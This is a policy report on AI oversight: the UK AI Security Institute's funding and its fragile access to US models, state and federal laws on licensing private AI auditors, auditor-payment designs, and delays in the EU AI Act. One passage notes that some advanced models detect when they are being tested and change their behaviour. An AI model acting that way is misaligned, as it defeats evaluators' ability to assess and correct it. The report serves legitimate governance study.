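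If $10 million is one-eighth of the British budget, that budget is about $80 million, which matches £60 million at roughly $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.3 times $15 million, and rounding or exchange rates could explain the small difference from "almost six". Because the loan runs out, the $10 million figure is the better guide to the center's lasting support, though $15 million better reflects what it can spend this year.

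Neither ratio seems to include the extra £120 million. If the government spreads it evenly over the same four years, the institute will have £90 million a year, or about 12 times the smaller American figure and 8 times the larger one.

A tester's budget affects what it finds as well as how many models it can test. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarizes a briefing in which the institute warned that low-budget tests can underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because the result depends on how much computing power the testers let the model use. A government could therefore make AI look safer by underfunding its testers.

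### The international network

Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their safety institutes in a network to coordinate testing across countries. Later that year, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1. The exercise showed that small differences in method could change the results, so institutes must agree on how to run the tests before comparing findings. Later exercises covered more languages, as well as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

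These exercises produced shared methods more than conclusions about new models. Meta had already released Llama 3.1 for anyone to download, so the institutes could all test it without special permission. The network has no power to obtain an unreleased model for its members.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Rost writes that the network has weakened because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments, and that its coordinating role is "increasingly nominal". The US center and the UK institute have a separate memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, though Transformer suggests the British side has made more of it.

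Britain now offers some of the same help directly. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies. The offer of expertise could give countries without a strong institute access to British capacity, but it would also make more countries depend on one institute, and through it on the developers that supply the models.

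The institute's most durable contribution may be Inspect, its software for testing AI models, which DSIT calls an international reference point. The institute released the code openly, so others can keep using it whatever happens to the institute. Rost counts this as a partial safeguard, since Inspect survived the 2025 change of name and remit. But Inspect does not give its users access to unreleased models or the authority to act on a bad result. Rost also stresses that some advanced models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, a problem Inspect cannot solve by itself.

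### Whether British tests filled the American gap

The US center's halt in June 2026 is a direct test of whether one safety institute can stand in for another. The British institute continued its work, publishing its briefing on test budgets in early July, about a month after the halt became public. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (debate in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

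Developers benefited most clearly, because they could use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Transformer counted several vulnerabilities from the UK institute and none from the US center in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. Readers of the cards learned at least part of what the UK institute had found. But developers decide what the cards include, so the US center may have found faults that it reported only in private.

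The British government benefited too, since it received the institute's advice directly. American officials could read the published British work, but there is no evidence that it shaped the decisions on Mythos or GPT-5.6, or that the British institute replaced the center's public reports on Chinese models, the work Senator Ted Budd most wanted resumed.

The institute also did not expand to fill the gap. It continued with the testing program and access agreements it had built before the halt. The two institutes therefore worked as partial substitutes, which somewhat supports the value of redundancy. The support for mutual reinforcement is weaker, because a respected British institute did not deter the White House from silencing the American one or persuade it to relent. The British institute's one visible political effect in Washington has been as an example. Charlie Bullock of the Institute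 for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good for the United States "to be able to do stuff that UK AISI does".

### What the institute loses without American models

Britain has no major AI developer, so the institute depends on foreign companies for the models it most needs to test. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

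Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who had told the US center to stop its public reports. A senior American official said the government wanted to protect US systems before partners received the models. That reason is plausible for models with strong hacking abilities, and the request may not have been aimed at the institute's independence.

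The institute kept some of its access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether the company was following the request or had already decided to limit the model.

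The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The two press reports are seventeen days apart, but the interruption was probably longer, because de Zoete had disclosed the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

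The reversal is the clearest case so far of someone successfully defending an AI oversight body. According to the British government's release, carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the evaluations followed work with developers and the US government. Narayan likewise credited "the conversations we've had". If he is right, the institute recovered because its own government negotiated for it. The US center had support from senators and developers, but its own government, which would normally have defended it, was restricting it.

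Access restored through diplomacy may not last. Narayan acknowledged this when he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The American request was informal, but the export controls on Mythos and Fable earlier in the year showed that Washington could also compel a company to withhold a model from foreigners.

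If access ended for good, the institute could still test models after release and study those that anyone can download. But it could no longer find faults in time for developers to fix them before release. Its findings would no longer appear in system cards, and skilled staff might leave for places with better access. Britain would also lose influence, since Burnham has used the institute's expertise to present the country as an honest broker on AI.

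The events of 2026 weaken the argument that safety institutes in different countries are unlikely to fail together. The White House cannot dismiss the British institute's directors or cut its budget, but within four months it halted the American center's reports and restricted the British institute's access to models. Institutes in other countries would face the same risk as long as they rely on models from American companies.

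### How the institute scores on six dimensions

Rost judges the institute on six requirements that political theory sets for legitimate authority. Each gets a score of strong, adequate, strained or failing.

| Dimension | What it asks | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the body justify its decisions in terms that people could accept? | Strained | Ministers created it without legislation and changed its mandate |
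| Accountability | Can an independent forum get information, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Adequate | It publishes evaluations and tools, and Parliament scrutinizes it |
| Corrigibility | Can anyone outside the developer correct, constrain or halt the AI system? | Failing | It cannot compel disclosure, order changes or block a release |
| Non-domination | Can affected people contest decisions? | Strained | Developers can withdraw cooperation and leave it no recourse |
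| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works best? | Adequate | It shares tools and works with other countries |
| Resilience | Can the arrangement survive stress without a single point of failure? | Strained | It has no legal basis, and nothing would replace it |

Corrigibility here refers to whether an outside authority can have the AI system corrected. The failing score follows directly from the institute's lack of powers, and perfect tests would not change it.

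The accountability score looks generous, because Rost's question is whether enforcement has been demonstrated, and the institute cannot impose any consequence on a developer. The reasons given for the score are mostly about how open the institute is about its own work. Rost also points out that nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. De Zoete did tell Parliament about Mythos 5.1, but a future director could stay silent.

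Developers' voluntary commitments score "strained" on corrigibility, higher than the institute, because developers can at least correct their own systems. This is not a reason to prefer self-regulation, since the institute adds to what developers can do for themselves and takes nothing away from it. Rost acknowledges that one analyst assigned all the scores using his own framework, and that six cases cannot show what causes a weakness. The table is more useful as a list of specific gaps than as a ranking.

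### A statute or flexibility

A statute could establish the institute and define its duties, so that ministers could no longer close it or narrow its remit by announcement. It could also require developers to submit models for testing. Rost says that a proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluation mandatory and so transform the corrigibility score, but that Parliament had not passed it by early 2026. By contrast, the American bill on the US center, H.R. 9363, would establish the center in law but leave testing voluntary.

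In the Commons in May 2026, a minister said Britain regulates AI at the point of use, with some additional voluntary requirements (Westminster Brief). Labour MP Anneliese Dodds then argued for compulsory requirements, saying that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Her example shows the limits of testing without enforcement, though requiring developers to submit models would not have helped unless someone could also act on the results.

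The case for staying flexible rests partly on the institute's record. It obtained early access to some of the most powerful models without any legal power, and ministers could expand it within months as the risks grew. Developers that cooperate willingly may share more than a law would require, and a detailed statute could soon become outdated as the technology changes. A British legal duty to share models would also be of little use if a foreign government opposed it. If Washington forbade a company to share a model, the company could comply with both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain.

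That last objection applies to compulsory testing and does not weaken the case for a founding statute. Still, a British statute protects less than an American one might, because a government with a Commons majority can usually repeal it. Repeal would be public and take some time, whereas today a minister can act alone.

The government has not committed to either reform. In October 2026 it promised to examine stronger legal protections and to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that serious AI incidents and near misses are reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential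 services that suffer an incident, and not to the companies that built the AI.

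## Private AI auditors and the public bodies that license them

Private AI auditors are companies, nonprofits and research groups outside government. No minister appoints their directors or sets their budgets, so a government cannot silence one with an internal instruction like the one that stopped the US center's public reports. In 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws on these auditors, and members of Congress proposed a national licensing system.

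Private AI auditors need public bodies to decide who is competent, to make developers open their files, and to act when an audit finds a fault. Illinois, the first state to make audits compulsory, does not require any before 2028, so the American record consists of statutes, bills and promises. An older experiment with pollution auditors in India provides evidence on how auditors behave when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

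### How independent verification is meant to work

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) recommends that legislators first decide which kinds of AI system need an assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO). It would not let IVOs decide which risks justify regulation, so that they can't be accused of choosing risks to suit their own views. Someone must then turn the legislators' aims into standards that auditors can check systems against, and many of the American bills acknowledge that such standards barely exist for AI.

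A licensing authority decides which organizations qualify as IVOs and keeps checking that they still qualify. Under current practice, the developer chooses the evaluator and often pays it. Before testing starts, the IVO should write down its question, the version of the system, its methods and the evidence it needs. The licensing authority judges whether the request for evidence is proportionate, and if the developer still objects, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.

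An IVO should be able to report that it could not get enough evidence, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on a private company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely information, and this weakened later audits.

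The full report goes to the developer and the licensing authority, while the public gets a structured statement of the result and its limits. The developer can correct the fault or dispute the finding, and the independent verification organization (IVO) retests any correction. If the developer does neither, a regulator or court has to step in, because an IVO cannot order the developer to do anything.

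An IVO therefore depends on a legislature, a standard-setter, a licensing authority, an arbitrator and an enforcer, and most of these are individually necessary. No new auditor can qualify without a licensing authority, and a report of serious failings may only embarrass the developer if there is no enforcer to act on it. Customers and insurers could partly replace the enforcer by refusing to deal with a developer that fails its audit, but only if they can read the report.

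Auditors also face technical limits that licensing can't remove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So a clean report from a skilled, honest auditor would still rest partly on trust in the company.

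### The state laws

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets these criteria, whichever is later. California and New York already had similar transparency and incident-reporting rules but did not require audits.

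The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, has no licensing step for auditors. The developer picks its own auditor, who must have demonstrated competence and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But no public body approves the choice, and the developer can hire a more agreeable auditor the following year.

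The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against. The act requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The act lists the subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer set the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties, so a developer could set lax thresholds, follow them and pass.

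The auditor delivers the report to the developer and has no duty to warn the state directly. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

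Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, through civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. An unfavorable audit does not itself bring a penalty or let the state block a model's release, but it could help the attorney general prove that a developer broke its own framework, which can bring a penalty. The attorney general is fairly independent of the governor because voters elect the two separately.

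California has created a process for licensing AI auditors without requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The official text of the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria and procedures for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the second, which creates a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 and from then on prohibits anyone unregistered from selling or conducting a covered AI audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a system needs to comply with state law.

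SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Its annual report to the agency and the legislature must cover its methods, governance and funding, but not what it found about any developer.

Lawmakers changed both bills as they moved through the legislature. An early version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate the private bodies for three years at a time, and courts would have presumed at the start of any injury lawsuit that a developer with a certified system had taken reasonable care (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). The final law moves designation to an agency in the governor's administration and makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. Without the presumption, developers have much less reason to volunteer for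 an audit, but a careless audit also gives them less protection from people their products have harmed.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor can still hope for a job offer the week after signing a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditor and client.

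The agency can investigate a registered auditor, remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. If the auditor is an accountant, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates, so the new regulator relies on the capacity of an existing one. A hostile administration could also use the power to remove auditors for its own ends. Under SB 813, the procedures for removing an IVO must take into account any conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity, objectivity or competence, which is broad enough to use against a strict auditor as well as a corrupt one. The registry's fees go into a special fund, but the agency can spend them only after the legislature appropriates the money.

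Connecticut passed a smaller scheme in May as part of HB 5222, now *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Department of Consumer Protection can select up to five IVOs for a pilot to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Participation is voluntary, but a company that passes can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, a reward closer to the one California dropped. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would have the attorney general issue voluntary licenses.

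| Law or bill | Is an audit compulsory? | Who approves the auditor? | What an audit leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Public summary; the attorney general can sue over violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Government Operations Agency | A court can consider the audit |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Department of Consumer Protection | Support for the company's case in civil suits |
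| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months for the largest developers | An under secretary of commerce | Corrective action, with emergency powers for the Commerce Secretary |

None of the three states has a complete system. Illinois created demand for audits but no authority to vouch for the auditors, while California created that authority but left demand to the market. Each state could partly fill the other's gap, since an Illinois developer could show that its auditor was competent by hiring one designated in California. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and she expects lawmakers to build on California's work.

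### A federal licensing office in the Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had drafted the Great American AI Act together, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill was still before House committees in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

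The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside review. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire and pay a third party to check each year whether it had followed its own safety framework. This resembles the Illinois audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also be assessed by a licensed IVO, every six months according to Kalkar and colleagues.

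The IVO would have to answer a harder question than the Illinois auditor does. It would assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Competent assessors could easily disagree, particularly about a risk that has never materialized.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. An IVO could lose its license for losing its independence, using obsolete methods or failing to follow the plan it submitted when it applied. It would also lose its license if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems, even when the developer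 is paying for the audit.

The licensing office is the weak point. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions. That line has the Commerce Secretary appoint the under secretary, and does not mention Senate confirmation, a fixed term or any limit on dismissal. The Commerce Secretary also oversees the US center, which lost its public voice in June.

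The FRONTIER Act takes licensing away from the center, where the Great American AI Act had put it, but keeps it in the same department. Kalkar and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act also asks the center to develop frameworks and standards for evaluation. One secretary would therefore control both the licenses and much of the technical guidance, which extends the common-fate problem to formally private bodies.

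A hostile secretary could prevent assessments without acting against any auditor. If the under secretary's post stayed empty or the licensing rules were never issued, there would be no licensed IVOs to carry out assessments. The bill would give the under secretary 180 days to write the rules, but governments often miss such deadlines. The safeguards against bad decisions are much stronger than those against inaction. Changing rules already in force would take time, because the under secretary would have to publish a proposal and take public comments, and opponents could then sue. Expert panels would also advise on granting and revoking licenses.

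The bill's best protection is the role it gives state attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss. They could opt in to receive reports, including reports and referrals from the IVO process. They could also help enforce the bill's transparency rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But the power to stop a dangerous model would stay with the federal executive branch. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary chose not to act, a state could fine the developer for concealing information, but the model could stay on the market.

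### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, but Illinois passed its law anyway. The June draft of the Great American AI Act included a preemption clause. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the clause could displace several state laws on developers, including three on the largest ones.

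The preemption clause divided Obernolte's own party. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). As of October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the draft and the FRONTIER Act as proposals and the state laws as enacted. The administration's opposition had not removed Illinois's audit requirement or California's licensing system, and in this respect the states have proved harder to weaken than the US center.

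Federal preemption of state laws would affect the resilience of oversight more than the content of the rules. With separate systems in several states, a federal official who refused to license auditors could not stop California from designating them or Illinois from requiring audits. A single national system could be stronger at first, with more frequent assessments and larger fines, and still be easier to disable. Developers can fairly complain that state rules differ, but several authorities could enforce one shared standard.

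Illinois found a way to reduce duplication without giving up its own law. Under the text the Senate passed, the state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law as equivalent, and a developer that declares it will follow that law counts as complying with the state's. The federal law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. If it stops meeting the conditions, the agency must update its guidance, which should bring developers back under the state's rules. The Illinois duty would therefore back up the federal one, provided that Congress does not preempt it.

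### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that these evaluators are to have "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. They could learn much more than they would from a yearly visit, such as how staff use a model internally or about a failed test that never reached a formal report.

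It is less clear who may publish the results. Disagreements over publication had already begun to threaten the evaluators' independence when Kalkar and colleagues wrote, and they also raise doubts about how much time and information evaluators will get. The promises do not bind the companies as a law would, and they give no outside body the power to hold back a release, so if an evaluator finds a serious fault, the developer decides what to do about it.

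Anthropic then worked with Accenture, a consulting firm, to set up an evaluation practice. More evaluators are useful because so few people can do the work, but a business that an AI developer helped to create will have to work harder to prove its independence. To become an IVO in California, it would have to convince the Government Operations Agency that its operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses.

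The safety accord that developers signed at the White House that month also provides for outside auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that dropped its auditor or ignored a bad report would break no law. Together, the accord and the evaluators' promises could encourage the complacency that some oversight scholars fear. Legislators might conclude that developers have already accepted outside checks and leave the bills that would require such checks in committee.

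### Spreading power, and who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues argue that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely on companies to assess themselves, or rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise and speed. Private firms can add capacity because they can pay more than a safety institute and hire without a minister's approval. Private auditing would also make it harder for a government to suppress findings it dislikes, because it would have to deal with several separate organizations, some of them abroad and none of them on its payroll.

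A government that cannot dismiss a private auditor can still refuse it a license, and threatening one auditor's license may make all the others more careful about what they write. However, closing an auditor this way takes more steps than instructing a government office. An auditor that loses its federal license can keep its staff, publish what its contracts allow and work in states or countries that still recognize it.

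Auditors can also share a dependence on the developers they check. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who share professional networks and ideas with those companies' staff, and they cite a warning that this could produce an intellectual "monoculture". Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an auditor that loses one as a client may lose much of its income, and other auditors can see what led to the loss. Five auditors that all fear losing the same clients provide much less redundancy than five independent auditors would.

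Public support for outside checks gives the auditors some legitimacy before they start. In a survey by Fathom, an organization that promotes IVOs, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. Since few people have seen an IVO at work, that support could fade quickly after one bad audit. Smith, McKenzie and Jones, in another survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, found that respondents rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. This is consistent with the argument that oversight mechanisms reinforce one another, though the survey measured opinions rather than results.

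Both papers on auditing come partly from people with a stake in the market. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations that evaluate AI, and the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two groups that test developers' models. Both papers criticize the present arrangement, in which developers choose and pay their auditors, even though some contributors' employers work under it.

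### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for their clients

The industrial Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to send its regulator a yearly report from an independent auditor. As in the Illinois law, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

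The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left roughly half of them under the old rules. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent teams repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant. According to the repeat measurements, the true share was 59%. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement.

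The figures show that a rule against tying the auditor's fee to the result, which Illinois and California both have, may not be enough. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to please the client even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The experiment cannot show which of the new rules helped most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A legislature that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller benefit.

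Randomly assigning auditors and repeating their checks would be harder for AI than for pollution. An inspector can measure pollution again with a second instrument and compare the result with a legal limit, but a model may behave differently under two reasonable tests, and there is no agreed threshold between safe and dangerous models. Random assignment needs a pool of auditors with similar skills, but the AI field has few auditors, and they specialize. Repeat checks need an independent body to perform them. A public safety institute could do this, and so improve private audits, by retesting a random sample of the models that auditors have passed. It would need to keep its access to models and its freedom to contradict an auditor in public.

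### Other ways to pay

In a pooled fund, developers pay a levy and an independent administrator pays the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues favour separating the payer from the evaluator, and would keep a protected reserve in such a fund to pay for a second opinion when a developer disputes a finding. The administrator would choose auditors who had no part in the original assessment. They adapted this second-opinion process from British financial regulation, where the regulator can order an expert review at the firm's expense.

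Illinois's emergency management agency can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the act, and a future amendment could use a similar levy to pay auditors. Paying auditors from a fund would reduce developers' influence over them but give influence to whoever runs the fund. A government that controlled the fund's administrator could delay payments or withhold money from the fund, just as California's legislature could withhold the registry's fees by declining to appropriate them. To prevent this, a law would have to let the administrator spend the levy without an annual vote and make the administrator hard to dismiss.

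An evaluation clearinghouse would address how auditors are chosen rather than how they are paid. Developers would submit their models to a central office, which would assign each model a qualified auditor. If the office chooses at random among qualified auditors, neither the developer nor the government can pick a friendly one. If officials choose by judgement, both have a reason to try to influence the office. A clearinghouse could also keep results in one place, so that a developer could not quietly replace an auditor who had found a fault. But audits would then depend on one more institution, and they would stop if it closed without a fallback that let developers hire auditors directly.

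If developers had to buy insurance, the insurer would choose the auditor. Because the insurer pays for accidents, it would have a reason to choose a strict auditor and to charge careless developers more. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require leading developers to hold explicit cover for AI risks when they sell to the state. They also want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude such risks from other policies. A broader duty to insure would work only if courts made developers pay for the harm they caused. The Illinois act gives victims no new right to sue, and the worst disasters it covers could cost more than any insurer can pay. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to the catastrophes most of these laws target.

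The fourth model is the trust through which Meta funds its Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews the company's decisions on online content. A company that puts several years' money into a trust cannot punish its overseers for a single decision by withholding the next payment. The money also doesn't come from a government budget, so a trust protects overseers from executive interference better than the other three models do. Its weakness is that the company decides whether to refill it. A trust that several developers must fund by law, with a term longer than a government's, would reduce the risk of pressure from both companies and the government. No American state has tried one for AI auditors.

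## AI Act authorities and data protection authorities in the European Union

The European Union has already put into law the kind of oversight chain that American lawmakers are still debating. Under its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, public authorities approve private assessors, who examine certain AI systems, and other authorities enforce the rules. Many of these bodies were not ready in time, and in July 2026 the Union postponed the main duties they were about to start enforcing.

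The Union's data protection authorities are older than the AI Act authorities and have much stronger legal protection against their own governments. Between 2010 and 2014, three governments lost cases about that protection in the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court. But in the Hungarian case, the ruling came more than two years after the official had lost his post.

### How the chain works

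The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. One is AI used for sensitive purposes that the act lists, such as biometric identification. The other is mainly AI used as a safety component in products that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as medical devices.

The European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, turn the act's general requirements into technical standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, submits a reference to it for publication in the Union's Official Journal. The standard then counts as harmonised, and authorities presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A company can comply without following a standard, but it has to show that its own method is good enough.

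Each member state must also have a notifying authority, which approves and monitors private assessors called notified bodies. It corresponds to the licensing authority in the American bills. Among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems ever need assessment by a notified body, so most providers in that group assess their own systems. Each state's market surveillance authority can demand documents, inspect companies and take dangerous systems off the market.

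Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body, if it has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. A delay in AI standards can therefore leave more manufacturers needing a notified body, and a state without a notifying authority cannot approve any under the act.

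### Which links were late

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name both kinds of authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their preparations, found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing or had not put their choice into law. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points, a role held by the market surveillance authority, covered only eight of the 27 states.

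The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the act, made a fuller count on 17 June 2026. Nine member states had named both authorities, 12 had only partly done so, and six had named neither. The first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in less than seven weeks.

The standards were late for other reasons. The newsletter adamleonsmith lists the complexity of the work, the standards organisations' limited resources, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

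In October 2025 the two organisations adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional and temporary measure". If the consultation on a draft went well, they would publish it without the usual final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. Companies and authorities accept a standard largely because it has broad agreement, so the faster procedure risked some of the standards' legitimacy to gain time.

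Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that the organisations adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. That was 73 days after the first high-risk duties were originally due.

### Why the Union postponed the duties

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
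|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The official explanation for the delay is lack of readiness. According to the preamble, the late standards and national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected, and common specifications and alternative guidance were late too. The standards organisations, national governments and the Commission therefore shared responsibility for the delay. The missed dates support this explanation, and a start in August 2026 would have left companies in many states without a complete set of authorities to deal with.

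But the legislators chose how long the postponement would be, and lack of readiness did not force them to make it this long. Most providers of AI for sensitive uses could still have complied, at greater cost and with less certainty. The legislators could, for example, have kept the duties and delayed the fines.

Late standards do not explain several other changes in the Omnibus, which show that the legislators were also responding to complaints about the burden itself. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. After stakeholders objected, the legislators required companies only to support the development of this knowledge. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component and removed machinery from the act's direct application, so most of the AI requirements will apply to it only through separate rules. But the Omnibus also banned AI systems that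 produce sexual images of real people without their consent and gave the Commission new enforcement powers, so it was not simply a concession to industry.

The choice of fixed dates is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it wanted the duties to start once standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The agreement described by the law firm Pinsent Masons made these the actual starting dates. This gave companies certainty, but finishing the standards early will no longer bring the duties forward. Lack of readiness probably explains why there was a delay, while pressure for lighter rules better explains the permanent changes. The evidence does not show how much of the 16-month delay is due to each.

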